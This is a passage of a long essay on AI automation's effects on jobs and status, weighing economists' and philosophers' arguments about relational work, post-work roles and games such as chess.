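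If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should also be growing unusually fast. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, with no increase in hours worked. But it has grown by an average of 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, barely above the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. Economists at the job site Indeed (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), commenting on the previous quarter, listed early effects of AI as one possible reason for the recent growth, along with other efficiency gains and better allocation of workers.

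### Young workers and AI

National totals could hide damage to a small group, most likely beginners in office jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After generative AI spread in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to others. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

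Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) is more reassuring. It linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out average changes of more than 1 per cent. Both findings could be right if firms keep their present staff and hire fewer beginners. Both also concern chatbots and early coding tools, which preceded the much more capable agents of 2026.

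Autor and Thompson's account suggests why beginners might suffer first. Juniors often do a profession's easier tasks, so when AI takes those over, experienced people become more valuable and fewer newcomers qualify, much as happened with accounting clerks. The profession could then keep its pay and prestige for a while as it became harder to enter, but it would have fewer junior jobs in which to train its next experts.

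Students may already be reacting. Business Standard reported in October 2026 (*Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*) that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science had fallen by more than 12 per cent that autumn, while overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes 27 per cent. The figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment data from colleges. They are better evidence of students' fears than of employers' actions. Graduate programmes also depend heavily on students from abroad, whose numbers can change for other reasons.

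### If machines could do the new tasks too

Most people who expect paid work to continue and most who expect it to end could agree on everything in the historical record. Trammell and Patel, for example, think machines and workers have been complements until now, so a century of rising wages is not evidence against their prediction. They expect the relationship to change only with full automation, which no country has reached.

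Every earlier machine could do only some kinds of work. Farm workers could move to factories and offices because a tractor could not operate a lathe or answer letters. Similarly, the accounting office rehired clerks only because software could not check for fraud or give advice. If software could do both for less than a clerk needs to earn, the office would use it for those tasks too, and additional customers would create no work for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect depends on new tasks that people do more cheaply than machines, and under full automation there are, by definition, no such tasks.

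AI agents have made this possibility less remote. By late 2026 they could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. A firm can also give the same system a new kind of task without buying a new machine. Past job creation is therefore a weaker guide to the effects of AI agents than it was to those of tractors or spreadsheets. However, the employment rate has not fallen much, and agents have so far done worse at open-ended work than at work that is easy to check.

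Pay in new occupations may be an earlier warning sign than total employment. So far, new work has paid more while few people had the skills for it. If machines learned new tasks as quickly as people did, that advantage would shrink sooner, and firms would give more of the new tasks to machines from the start. The work left for people would increasingly be work that customers want a person to do, even when a machine could do it as well.

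## The case that demand for status would keep people employed

Even if machines could do every task, buyers might still want a person to do some of them. In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) argue that this demand gives paid work a future and that it comes from a desire for status. They think economists have focused on which tasks machines can do more cheaply and neglected what people would buy once machines had made them rich.

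The argument starts from conspicuous consumption, which means buying things because others will see them and rank the buyer by them. Nobody can buy status directly, since other people confer it, so people buy visible things instead. For example, a pair of Prada trainers costs €870 and, apart from showing the logo, does nothing that a much cheaper pair wouldn't do. Such a purchase impresses people only while most of them can't afford it. Once everyone can, buyers who care about rank move on to something else.

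### A machine that makes everything free

Alfano and Maffettone imagine an "all you can want machine" that produces any good, and most services, at no cost. At first only some people have one. The most popular products become free early, and whatever still needs human labour becomes expensive by comparison. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Playing a string quartet takes as much labour as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will leave for other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Alfano and Maffettone accept that employers might want less labour at this stage because it costs more.

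Once everyone has a machine that can make goods such as trainers, the price of anything it can make falls to zero. The trainers no longer give their wearer status, because any neighbour can have an identical pair. Human time stays scarce, since each person has only 24 hours a day. People who want status would therefore look for goods and services that take up somebody's time, such as a hand-sewn dress instead of the machine's perfect copy, and they would have to employ someone to provide them.

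Something like this already happens. Machines make furniture and dresses more cheaply than people do, and the handmade versions have become luxuries, whose small flaws are sometimes part of the appeal. Alfano and Maffettone also mention Charles Tyrwhitt, a British shirtmaker that will embroider a customer's initials on shirts that are not handmade. This example weakens their argument, because buyers evidently like the look of handwork but a machine can supply it, and human time marks rank only if other people can tell that it went into the product. Alfano and Maffettone concede that their argument would fail if machines could replicate human beings, but a good imitation of handwork might be enough for a buyer who only wants to impress.

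### What buyers would pay with, and who could afford it

When ordinary goods are free, nobody will work for them. Alfano and Maffettone argue that people would work to buy other people's time instead. They would still use money, because a tailor rarely wants exactly what a customer can offer. A gardener would work ten hours for a neighbour and spend the earnings on ten hours of a tailor's work.

If every hour cost the same, each person could command only as many hours of other people's time as they gave, and nobody would get ahead by trading. To command more than the average, a person would need to work longer, have skills that others prize, or start with more money. Alfano and Maffettone agree that some people's time would fetch more than others', so inequality would survive. The amount of work would also depend on how many people wanted rank badly enough to serve others for it, since anyone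 indifferent to rank could stay at home with the machine. Alfano and Maffettone don't estimate that number.

A larger problem is that they assume everyone is given the machine, perhaps by a benevolent government. The pessimistic argument depends on concentrated ownership, which this assumption removes. They acknowledge that they have not modelled how the distribution of wealth would change during the transition.

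Suppose instead that one adult in twenty owns the machines and the other nineteen own nothing. The owners could easily pay wages, because the nineteen need food and housing, which cost the owners very little. But each owner can use only so much service. If all nineteen worked 40 hours a week, each owner would have to use 760 hours of service. An owner is awake for about 112 hours a week, so nearly seven people would have to serve each owner at every waking moment.

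Some services don't need the buyer's presence. A garden or a hand-sewn wardrobe can take up thousands of hours, and a large entourage may be worth having for its size alone. The workers would also buy from one another. If they spent half their wages on human services, total pay for such work would be twice what the owners spent on it. So full employment is possible in this world, but with nineteen sellers for each rich buyer, the buyers would probably set the terms. Alfano and Maffettone expect workers to be able to turn down bad jobs because the free machine covers their needs, much as a generous basic income would, but people who own no machine lack that protection.

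### Imas and the relational sector

Alex Imas makes a broader case in the essay *What will be scarce?* (April 2026). Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects spending to shift to the "relational sector", which sells goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. The sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, hotel staff and artists. These fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas claims only that the sector will stay large enough to keep labour's share of income well above zero, not that the share won't fall. The argument applies mainly to rich countries, where rising incomes could pay for the shift.

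The opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chief executive credited ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes on cups, and a fully automated café could offer the same cups and seats.

The main evidence is historical. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) presents a model of growth in which people buy different things as they get richer, not just more of the same. The model fits the decline of farming, the rise and later fall of manufacturing, and the growth of services. Imas reports that, in the paper's estimates, rising income explains more than 75 per cent of the movement between sectors and changes in relative prices explain about a quarter.

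Household budgets fit this too. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, which both Imas and Trammell cite, the economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce.

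The budget figures don't show whether rich families wanted to be served by people or wanted services that only people could provide. These families paid for tutors and restaurant meals when no machine could teach a child or wait tables. They may have wanted only the lesson and the dinner, in which case they would switch once a machine did either job better.

### Experiments on exclusion

Imas thinks the demand for relational goods would be hard to satisfy because part of it is comparative. The idea comes from the literary scholar René Girard, who held that people want things because others want them. Imas and Madarász (2023) expressed it as a formula in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. The value of a good to its owner is how much the owner likes it, plus some multiple of how much more a person who cannot have it likes it. They estimated the multiple at about 0.9 from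 their first experiment, though they put little weight on the figure. At that multiple, a shirt that the owner would otherwise value at $4 would be worth $6.70 to the owner if somebody who valued it at $7 had to go without.

The researchers ran four experiments, two in a laboratory with a custom T-shirt and two online with a print of a painting one of them had made.

| Good and setting | People | Who might miss out | Result |
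|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt, enough for every buyer | 118 | A few people, by dice | Median offer rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| T-shirt, one for the highest bidder | 274 | A few people, by dice | Average bid rose by $0.78 |
| Art print, online | 446 | One, two or three others, by coin flips | Average offer rose by $0.68 between one and three, if the others liked the print at least as much |
| Art print, online | 100 | 40 of the 100, at random | Median offer rose from $4 to $6 |

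In the first experiment, participants wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random and sold a shirt to everyone who had offered at least that much, so participants had no reason to understate or exaggerate. The shirts were identical and nobody competed for them, so only the exclusion of others could explain the doubled median.

In the auction, bids stayed close to their ordinary level when the experimenters excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. Bidders seem to have enjoyed having what others wanted, and the shortage of places alone had little effect. This preference is common but far from universal. In the two online experiments, slightly more than half of participants offered more when others might miss out, and about a fifth offered less.

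Imas's essay describes the rise in both the first and the last experiment as roughly a doubling, but in the last one the median rose by half. More seriously, none of the four experiments varied whether a person or a machine had made the good. They show that excluding others from a good raises demand for it, and the owner of an automated factory could profit from that by making only ten copies of a shirt. The online buyers were anonymous, so Imas and Madarász measured a private pleasure in having what others lack rather than status in the sense of other people's esteem.

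### Do buyers pay more for human work?

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the link to human labour more directly by asking people to bid on art prints. Human-made work gained 44 per cent in value when it was the only copy instead of one of many, and AI-made work gained 21 per cent. Imas concludes that AI makes a thing seem reproducible however few copies exist. The essay gives no sample size, and Imas described the result differently in a 2026 interview with Patel, comparing a single print with an edition of 500 and saying that edition size made no difference for AI-made work. If the 21 per cent figure is right, exclusivity also raises the value of AI-made work, by about half as much.

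Other studies of art find a preference for human work. According to Columbia Business School, participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people found a piece labelled as human-made more creative when shown beside works labelled as AI-made than beside other human works.

The result is different for computer games. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a small market with 1,025 participants. Human designers took a plain game, such as falling blocks, and improved it through three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI also designed games alone, from a single prompt and without testing them. Buyers said how much they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for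 the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's.

Labels showing who had designed each game didn't help the human designers. Across the studies, buyers valued the AI's games at 6.8 cents more than the human designers' games without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, and the change could easily be chance. Without labels, buyers could not tell the AI's games from the human designers'. When there were labels, buyers remembered them correctly for 93 per cent of games, so they had noticed them. Telling some buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

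This is the strongest evidence against Imas's view, but software is a poor test of that view because it can be copied endlessly and the buyers knew nothing about the designers except that they were human. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between a maker and a customer might bring out a preference that a label does not, and they doubt that their findings extend to markets with stars, such as music. They expect the findings to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. A "made by humans" label seems to offer those jobs little protection.

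### How labour could end up with nearly all income

Philip Trammell had taken up the question a few weeks before Imas, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Trammell doubts that a preference for human work will save labour's share, but first shows how it could. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. This is not a strong preference for people. Machines alone can bring satisfaction close to 10, and all the human services in the world can add at most 1.

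People divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each good brings the same satisfaction. The price of each good is therefore proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human services. If each person supplies one unit of human services and the number of machines keeps growing, spending changes as follows.

| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more unit | Value of one more unit of human service | Share of spending on human services |
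|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Machine-made goods become so plentiful that an extra one is worth almost nothing. Their price eventually falls by more than half each time their quantity doubles, so total spending on them shrinks. The supply of human services can't grow like this, so they keep their value and people spend almost their whole budget on them. Labour's share of income rises towards 100 per cent even though machines can do everything.

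Standard growth models rarely produce this result. According to Trammell, most treat consumer goods and machines as one kind of output, and assume that rich and poor divide their budgets the same way.

### Trammell's reasons for doubt

The formula contains only one thing that stays scarce, and Trammell lists many others. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and patented products are in limited supply whatever machines can do. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American output. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent, and the wages they pay make up less than 0.6 per cent, so minerals are as plausible a candidate as performers to dominate the economy. Other goods matter because somebody else has them. A country that doubles its army gains little if its rival does the same, but it still can't safely stop. Some people also never tire of what capital can buy, such as longer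 life or, for certain utilitarians, the creation of happy artificial minds.

Enjoying human services also takes time. Trammell changes the formula to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L,

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human services and N is the quality of what machines offer. If N is 2 and machine-made goods are plentiful, an hour with the machines is worth 2 and an hour with a human performer is worth 1. Nobody would choose the performer, even for nothing. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and Trammell thinks a free ride with the driver wouldn't change their minds. Appetite and space in the home impose similar limits on human cooking and handmade furniture.

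This objection is stronger for concerts than for care. A concert uses up the listener's evening, but a nanny frees up time for parents, and someone confined to bed has many free hours. How much the objection matters depends on which services people would mainly buy.

Trammell's most important objection is that machines will also invent new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers, whose songs take as long to sing as ever. Singers still receive a negligible share of spending today, because people found cars and smartphones to buy. Likewise, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth now, because rivals kept bringing out new drinks.

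New products raise the ceiling on what machines can offer if the formula's first term becomes N(1 − e^−K/N), where N grows as people or machines invent things. If everyone still supplies one unit of human services, those services get 9 per cent of spending when K and N are both 10, and 1 per cent when both are 100. Hubmer's data fit this pattern, as Trammell reads them. At any given time richer households favour labour-intensive goods, but labour's share has still fallen because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

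The last objection, to arguments like Alfano and Maffettone's, is that rich people can compete for status by owning things instead of buying other people's time. They already buy sports teams, racehorses and newspapers, or found rocket companies, and in the purest case they compete over their place on the list of the richest. Trammell adds that wealth will concentrate among people who prefer to compete this way, because they save more. Once machines build machines, two such people could be enough to drive labour's share of income towards zero. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could take large dividends from Meta and spend them on personal services, but leaves most of his wealth in the company to build more data centres.

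### Where Imas and Trammell still disagree

Imas replied to Trammell in the April essay, and the two continued in the comments beneath it and in the interview with Patel. Imas's main objection is that singers and ballerinas are the wrong examples. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. If machines took over everything except the conversation, patients might still pay more for a human doctor, and the job would become more relational. Imas also thinks medieval comparisons are misleading, because medieval buyers had no automated alternative to a craftsman. Today's rich can choose one, yet they still buy handmade clothes and hire cooks.

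Trammell replied that today's rich can choose only among the products that exist today. A middle-class person now is much richer than a medieval lord was but arguably spends a smaller share on human services, because so much else has become available. A future middle class could likewise spend a smaller share on them than billionaires do now. Trammell conceded that the relational share may have risen over the centuries if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational. Imas conceded that the essay had overstated the difference between their questions. In response to the point that the rich are interested in accumulating capital, Imas argued that they would invest less and consume more if returns on it fell.

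Both might change their minds if they knew how much extra people would pay to have a human do a particular task, but hardly anyone has measured it. In the interview, Imas proposed asking people what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and then for the same service with one task left to a person. Conlon and Schwardmann's games are a rough version of this for one product. Nobody seems to have done the same for nursing or teaching, where a preference for people is more plausible.

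Labour's share of income may matter less for jobs than this dispute suggests. If the economy grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 53 per cent to 5, the same number of workers would earn about nine times as much as now. Trammell allows that wages could rise in this way, but also that they could fall to zero. Even if the very rich competed only over their fortunes, everyone else could still buy human services from one another, provided they had their own income. Work could then remain common even if almost all income went to capital, but the owners of capital would be far richer than workers could hope to become.

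### Would these jobs carry standing?

Alfano and Maffettone argue that buying human time raises the buyer's status. They say much less about the seller's status. They do argue that workers could find purpose in meeting other people's wants, including the want for status. But a worker could find purpose in a job without gaining status from it, because status depends on what others think of the job.

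In the American prestige ratings of 2012, relational jobs ranked almost anywhere, with schoolteachers well above the typical job and people who clear restaurant tables near the bottom. Jobs with higher pay and more education tended to rank higher. Relational work might come to pay well if human time became the main scarce good. But if customers mostly wanted a human presence, the work would need less training, which would lower its prestige both directly and by lowering pay, since jobs that almost anyone can do tend to pay badly. Inventory clerks lost pay in this way when computers took over the skilled part of their work. The same might happen to teachers who comforted and encouraged children while machines taught them.

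Workers have higher standing when customers seek them out by name. The price of a human-made print fell once there were 500 copies, which Imas attributed to the loss of a connection with the artist. A tailor or hairdresser with loyal customers has some of that connection, and it gives standing to both the worker and the customer. The seventh attendant in an owner's entourage has none of it, and is close to the servants whose situation Meade found hideous. Meade thought the same services would not be humiliating between people of similar wealth, so who owns the machines affects both the standing and the number of these jobs.

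Esteem for personal service can also change without a change in pay. Spain's care assistants rose far up the prestige ranking while the ranking of jobs by wages hardly moved. But the raters knew that patients depended on these assistants. They might think less of a carer whom a machine could replace, even if patients still liked having a human carer. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with game designers gives a small hint of how being replaceable might feel. After watching the AI design a game by itself, the designers made somewhat better games and enjoyed the work about as much as before, but they took slightly less pride in the result and would pay less to show it to others.

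## The case that other roles and pursuits would give people standing

People already earn some esteem for unpaid activities, such as raising children well or running a youth club. If machines took most jobs, this esteem might replace part of the standing that a job title gives. The hope that people would live better without paid work is old. Robert Skidelsky, the biographer of the economist John Maynard Keynes, recalls in *The good life after work* (2019) that Aristotle imagined mechanical slaves leaving citizens free for higher pursuits. Mill, Marx, Keynes and Bertrand Russell had similar hopes. Skidelsky adds that they were all workaholics who objected only to "working for hire".

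Stevenson makes the modern version of this case in her chapter on a world after AGI. She worries less about a shortage of goods than about norms that change too slowly. In her view, parents, carers, neighbours, mentors, coaches and citizens already do much of what makes life go well. These roles could become a source of pride if societies recognised them, put resources into them and gave people free time at the same hours.

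Her evidence is mostly about purpose. Across 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose, but the difference disappears after accounting for how religious people are. In a Japanese government survey begun in 2024, people's sense of *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living, depended more on volunteering and community life than on income. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, she went further in 2026, telling an audience that work does not deliver meaning for most American workers.

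The comparison between countries only weakly supports that last claim, because people in poor countries also work. A survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India (Jacobs 2026, *What is Work For?*) points the other way. A third of workers valued their job mainly for purpose, learning or a feeling of contributing, and only 26 per cent mainly for the pay. Purpose is also different from standing. A woman who nurses her father through a long illness may find great purpose in it while hardly anyone outside the family notices.

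### Housewives and household appliances

Stevenson's main historical case is women who kept house before washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food. They worked from dawn to dusk, washing clothes they had often sewn themselves, beating rugs on a line and cooking from raw ingredients. Law and custom kept many of them from holding jobs, running businesses or opening bank accounts. Stevenson argues that they still built dignity from their skill at this work and from their ties to family, neighbours and congregations.

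Household machines removed much of the toil from housework, but at first they freed little time. Families came to expect cleaner houses, whiter laundry and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers combined did in 2011.

As housework became less necessary, many women felt that it had lost its point. In *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), the American writer Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name". She wanted women to use the time that machines saved them for education, civic life, creative work and, in many cases, a paid job. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century. The Australian writer Germaine Greer thought this a poor sort of liberation because it replaced one narrow measure of women's worth, a perfect house, with another, a career.

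Stevenson expects AI to do something similar in offices. She predicts that employers will first demand more and better-polished work, and that people may feel superfluous before they find new sources of identity. The experience of the women Friedan described supports this warning better than it supports Stevenson's hope that societies will honour roles outside work. Those women were already mothers, neighbours and members of congregations, and these roles had not been enough for them. Much of their new standing came from employment, which would not be available if machines did nearly all the jobs. Greer's alternative, a society that does not value people by what they produce, is closer to what full automation would require, but the United States did not try it.

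A defender of Stevenson could reply that housewives were unhappy because they had no choice. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which mothers' wellbeing depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, below even those who worked out of financial need and would rather have been at home. Housewives also depended on one man's income. When American couples divorce after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and the man's by 21 per cent. A basic income paid to each person would reduce that dependence. But it would not help people who wanted a job and could not get one, which was the worst position for the mothers in the study.

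The new roles also did not make women happier on average. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, the economist Marinescu notes that American women's life satisfaction fell over several decades while their economic position improved. It fell among both working mothers and mothers at home. Marinescu suggests the reason was a new norm that a woman had to succeed at both a career and a family. If so, a society can add a respected role without relieving people of the old one.

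In Stevenson's account, many men lost the status of sole provider as physical work lost value and women entered the labour force. Those who lost steady work often also withdrew from their roles as partners, parents, neighbours and volunteers. If a man needs a job to feel entitled to his other roles, those roles cannot easily replace the job.

### What people say they would do

Jacobs asked respondents how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income. They could choose several activities from a list of nine. The survey also offered them a guaranteed income to leave their present job, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising in steps to 120 per cent. The third column below covers people who accepted one of these offers.

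| Main reason for valuing the job | Share of workers | Median offer accepted, as a share of salary | Common plan on a basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 33% | 80% | Volunteering or caring (57%) |
| Pay | 26% | 70% | Leisure or travel (79%) |
| Company of others | 23% | 70% | Volunteering or caring (51%) |
| Status | 17% | 60% | Another job or a business (55%) |

Many people say they would take up the kinds of roles Stevenson describes. But the workers who care most about status would leave their job for the least money, and most of them would then look for other paid work. Jacobs suggests that they see a basic income as security while they pursue a more prestigious job or start a firm. Age, education and similar traits explain part of the difference between this group and the others. After adjusting for these traits, 49 per cent of the status group would seek paid work, compared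 with 47 per cent of the groups who care most about purpose or company.

These answers to a hypothetical question come from people who live where jobs bring standing, so they show where people would look for status now. People might look elsewhere if hardly anyone had a job. The answers do suggest that volunteering and care would attract people who like them for their own sake sooner than people who want recognition.

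### Danaher's case for games

John Danaher, a law lecturer at the University of Galway, welcomes the end of paid work in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) and, more briefly, in the chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019). In the chapter, he accepts that many people like their jobs but objects to the system around them, in which employers have arbitrary power over workers, employment is insecure, and staying employable takes up people's time and thoughts. He argues that taking a job is sensible for each person, but that when everybody does so the result is bad for most of them.

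Danaher sees a problem with his own proposal. Machines good enough to end paid work would also do science and relieve suffering better than people can, so people would lose the obvious alternatives to a job too. He calls this severance, because it cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world. One answer is to merge people with machines so that people can keep up. Danaher considers this at length and rejects it. As Dublin Review of Books' *What are we going to do?* (2019) explains, he thinks it would make people too dependent on technology and would still demand a life of work.

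Danaher's preferred answer is a life of games, in the broad sense used by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to use clubs. Danaher adds that a game must serve no larger purpose. By this definition, a blacksmith who forges a sword by hand would be playing a game if factories made better swords and nobody paid for the handmade one. The result would be trivial, but the blacksmith could still gain real skill and friendships.

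Danaher offers three arguments that people could flourish this way. The first, about craft, follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues such as courage exist only within particular activities, so a person can be a courageous footballer but not simply courageous. Almost any activity can support virtues if people pursue it seriously and it has roots in their culture. Danaher thinks craft would do better without the need to earn, because that need pushes makers towards mediocre mass production.

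Another argument draws on Hannah Arendt's ranking of human activities. She ranked labour, which keeps bodies alive, lowest, followed by work, which makes lasting things, and then action, which means doing something new with or in front of other people. Danaher thinks games leave more room for action than most jobs do. He also defends idleness, arguing that people who don't have to please an employer or a market can live by their own choices.

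All three are arguments about living well, and Danaher promises very little about status. He counts the desire for fame and status among the pressures that spoil games and expects it to survive the end of work, but he argues that removing the pressure to earn would still be an improvement. MacIntyre's condition that an activity needs roots in a culture is the part that bears on whether strangers would respect a jobless person. People esteem a fine violinist partly because they know what good playing sounds like. A new game with a few hundred players could bring its champion little esteem outside that group.

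### Frase's many rankings

Danaher wants people to choose among many ways of life. In the 2011 essay *Four Futures*, the sociologist Peter Frase describes what such variety could do to status. He sorts automated futures by whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical. He calls the equal and abundant future communism, and expects that people in it would still compete for esteem, which would stay scarce.

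Frase argues that under capitalism all status rankings line up, if imperfectly, with a master ranking by money. In the communism he describes, no ranking would stand above the rest, and people could not convert one kind of esteem into another. A person's reputation as a musician, for example, would be independent of their reputation as a political activist.

Having more pursuits to be ranked in would give more people a chance to rank highly in at least one. With ten unrelated rankings in which everybody takes part, about 65 people in 100 would be in the top tenth of at least one. In practice the number would be lower, because health, confidence and free time help with most pursuits, so the same people would tend to do well in several. How far this would reduce competition for status is a separate question.

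The premise that money sets the main social ranking is probably too strong. Once education was taken into account, income hardly mattered on Chan and Goldthorpe's friendship scale, so education may be a better candidate for the main ranking, and it would not disappear with wages.

The law professor Frank Pasquale, who reviewed Frase's book for Commonweal in 2017, pointed out that no machine can copy the best places to live in a city or the most powerful offices. He also asked who would decide each person's place in all these rankings. Frase's example is the novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, in which people earn points for the goodwill of others and the points determine who runs things. Frase admits that popular people could use their popularity to gain more. A reviewer for boundary 2 objected that such online reputation rankings belong in a dystopia. The New Inquiry's *The End Is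 Always Near* adds that without shared norms people might stop caring about any pursuit.

### Chess and Go after computers

Chess and Go provide a partial test of these hopes, because machines overtook the best players years ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2006 a program on an ordinary computer could beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik. In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one in 2016. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites the fact that superhuman machines have done little harm to sport as evidence that contests between people may be enough to provide meaning.

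Chess supports this case because people still play and watch it even though computers play much better than any human. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022. Some people have several accounts and many rarely play, but the number is far too large for a dying game. Much of the growth came from the pandemic and *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama that 62 million households watched in its first four weeks, according to Netflix. Programs also play one another in regular tournaments, but far fewer people watch these than watch human games.

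Earnings in chess are less encouraging. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for about $3 million in 1990, which was worth more than twice as much after inflation. Computers may not be the reason for the decline, because the Cold War had made their rivalry unusually valuable to sponsors. Below the very top, many players support themselves by teaching. About 2,000 people are grandmasters, roughly one for every 50,000 accounts on Chess.com.

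Fame of this kind could therefore never replace the standing that jobs give most adults. But the game also supports modest standing. Every regular player has a rating that rises and falls with results, and a club's best player enjoys some respect there despite being far below grandmaster strength. Ratings also resolve Pasquale's question about who decides the ranking, because results determine them. Mentors and neighbours would be much harder to rate, and few people would welcome a public score for parenting.

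Not every top player adjusted. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said that even the best player now faced an opponent that no one could defeat. Human contests also depend on keeping machines out. Chess sites have to look for players who secretly use programs, because a win means little to an opponent who suspects a computer chose the moves.

Chess is an easy case for two reasons. Nearly all its players have a job, study or have retired, so chess adds to standing that they get elsewhere. Chess moves also never had a practical use outside the game. People did need the long calculations that human "computers" once did by hand, and no audience gathered to watch those workers once machines took over. Admiration for human performance survives most easily where people always valued the performance itself, as in sport or music, which is not true of most jobs.

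### The objection from being needed

Some philosophers would say that work earns people esteem because others need it done, which isn't true of games and hobbies. Axel Honneth distinguishes three kinds of recognition: love from those close to us, equal rights under the law, and esteem for what we contribute. According to Marco Angella's summary of a 2010 article by Honneth, the division of labour is central to one of these, and people help keep their society going and form their own identity through work. Jean-Philippe Deranty's *Post-work society as an oxymoron* argues that societies should therefore transform work instead of trying to leave it behind.

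Full automation makes the objection stronger. If a machine could do everything a person does, and do it better, nobody would lose anything when that person stopped. Others might still praise the effort, but in much the way adults praise a child's drawing. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that people may feel socially useless even if they keep working, and may turn to consumption as a substitute for purpose.

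The housewives Friedan wrote about fit the objection closely. They lost their sense of purpose as their households stopped needing their work, although they were as busy as before. Chan and colleagues report that older people gain more from volunteering when they feel appreciated, which also fits the objection.

One reply is that the objection ties esteem to contribution, and people can contribute without earning a wage. Those who care for relatives or run a food bank already contribute a great deal, so Honneth's theory gives a reason to honour them. Yet Honneth rejects basic income, which would support such people. *The sovereign worker* criticises him for this and for basing his view of work's value on a narrow range of places and social settings. The reply from contribution works as long as carers and volunteers do something machines cannot. Under full automation, it would also depend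 on people preferring human care.

Marinescu answers that a person's attitude matters more than the task, and cites Hirayama, the main character of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who finds joy in cleaning public toilets carefully. But Hirayama has a job that meets a public need, so the example supports Honneth about as well as it supports Marinescu.

Some needs can be met only by a particular person. A child wants its own parent at the school play, and a better companion would not console someone who had lost an old friend. Machines would not remove needs like these. In Honneth's terms, though, the parent and the friend receive love rather than esteem. Love comes from a few people, and it does little for a person's standing among strangers or for someone without close family or friends.

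People can be esteemed without doing useful work. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* notes that eighteenth-century aristocrats did not work for pay, yet they were esteemed. Chess champions are another example, but both groups are small.

Games and other shared pursuits can also create needs of their own. An amateur football team needs a goalkeeper, a choir needs tenors, and a chess player needs an opponent of about the same strength. A machine could fill any of these places, but the others would no longer have the match or choir they wanted. A goalkeeper who turns up every week is useful to the team and earns its respect, even if other teams have better goalkeepers. Far more people can earn this kind of respect than can become famous grandmasters, though it comes only from people who know the team or group.

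## What people lose besides pay when they lose a job

People who lose a job usually lose their wage, routine, colleagues and a recognised place in society all at once. To show that jobs give people standing, researchers therefore need evidence that people miss something besides the money, routine and company. They have looked for this evidence since the 1930s.

### Marienthal and Jahoda's list

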